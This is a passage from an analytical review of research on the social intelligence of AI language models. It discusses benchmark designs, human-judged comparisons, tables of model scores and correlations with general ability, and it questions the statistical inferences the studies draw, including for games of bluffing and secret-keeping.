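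Wang and colleagues used people as judges on a much larger scale. In one of their 5,702 scenarios, two former coworkers, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised a lot of money, while Jamie's department is losing staff. Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at two in the morning. The model has to write down what both of them probably feel and want, then reply as Alex. A job offer might help Jamie or humiliate him, and if Alex doesn't mention the company's success, that might seem tactful or insincere.

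At least three trained annotators compared each pair of anonymous responses, judging the thinking and the behaviour separately. They cast 17,676 votes on 15 models and had to explain their choices. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest. Six of the ten most common topics in the explanations concerned behaviour, and most of the comments on those topics were negative. For example, annotators complained that models failed to calm conflicts or reach a real conclusion.

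Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much weaker at acting than at understanding. The comments support this, but people may also find it easier to criticise a clumsy reply than a mistaken guess about Jamie's feelings. The annotators were bystanders, too, and a bystander at Ruth's meeting might have thought her remark was kind, while only the new colleague could have said how it felt to him.

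Pan and colleagues argue that evaluation should cover people's experience of a system and its effects on their social skills, relationships and well-being. That would require following real users over time. For example, a companion program could win most comparisons of single replies even if using it for a year left a lonely person with fewer friends.

### Understanding, conduct and general ability

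Psychologists wanted to know whether people who understand others also deal with them well, and whether either ability differs from general intelligence. Researchers can now ask the same questions about AI models.

Zamani and colleagues used the same 200 online discussions to test both facets. A model had to pick which of two replies changed the poster's mind. To test the cognitive facet, it also had to read the post and one reply and predict what the poster would believe, feel and intend next. The table shows some of their 2026 results.

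| | Picking the successful reply | Predicting belief | Predicting emotion | Predicting intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-397B, without step-by-step reasoning | 76.0% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% |
| Three people, average | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

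DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to resemble Ruth, since it predicted beliefs and intentions well but was poor at choosing what to say. Zamani and colleagues suggest that it has trouble comparing two arguments. But its score of 62 per cent comes from only 200 discussions, which gives a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so chance could explain much of its shortfall.

The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two facets, but it can be calculated from the paper's scores. Across the 15 sets of results, the correlation between a model's average on the three prediction scores and its score for picking replies is .60, or .76 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For comparison, Wong and colleagues had found a correlation of .54 in people between social perception and how well they handled a first meeting.

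The correlation for models doesn't show that understanding people helps a model persuade them. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models did better at nearly everything, so size could account for much of the correlation. Successful replies also averaged 242 words, against 155 for unsuccessful ones, so a model with no insight into the poster could do fairly well by preferring longer replies. But when Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs most unequal in length, the scores fell only modestly and the order of the models hardly changed.

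Xu and colleagues found that their social test correlated less with academic tests than the academic tests did with one another, and concluded that models have a distinct social intelligence. This inference repeats an old mistake, because a poor test also correlates weakly with other tests, and they had no second social test to check theirs against.

Wang and colleagues similarly claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving. They point to pairs of models that do about equally well at science and programming but differ widely in their social ranking. Yet the smallest models ranked near the bottom, as they usually do on academic tests, which would be unlikely if the two kinds of ability were unrelated.

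He and colleagues compared performance in their games with performance on several outside tests, which is closer to what Campbell and Fiske recommended. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, FANToM tests theory of mind, and PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognises when it shouldn't share private information.

| In the games | MMLU-Pro | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | .79 | .83 | .28 |
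| Rating in games with hidden roles | .81 | .87 | .32 |
| Rating in simple games of strategy | .56 | .47 | .04 |
| Keeping the secret in Chameleon | between .34 and .51 | .85 | .76 |
| Keeping the secret in Spyfall | between .34 and .51 | .91 | .65 |

Winning correlated almost as strongly with general knowledge as with theory of mind. Wechsler would have expected this, since he thought social intelligence was general intelligence applied to people. Keeping a secret, however, correlated more strongly with the two social tests than with general knowledge, a pattern psychologists had looked for over decades and seldom found.

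The result is promising, but with only ten models, a correlation of .51 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about .86, so it may not differ from .85. The models also ranged from very small ones to GPT-5-mini, and differences in size tend to make any two abilities look related.

Qi and colleagues' results seem to point even more strongly to a separate skill. Models scored lowest on communication (42.8 per cent, against 51.8 for people). The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were the worst at it, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at it despite being the worst overall. But there were only 12 communication questions, each asked three times. Claude got 18 of the 36 answers right and GPT-5.5 got 13, a difference equivalent to about two questions. The models also only ranked written responses and didn't have to hold a conversation, although some questions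 were about conversations with several turns.

Thorndike supposed that someone who was good at one way of managing people would be good at others. The game results partly support this. Models that did well in games with hidden roles also tended to do well in games about forming alliances (a correlation of .88), but their rankings were different in the bargaining and bluffing games. GPT-5-mini, one of the two strongest players overall, with GPT-4o, accepted 81 per cent of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in three of the games, including one about bluffing a customs inspector.
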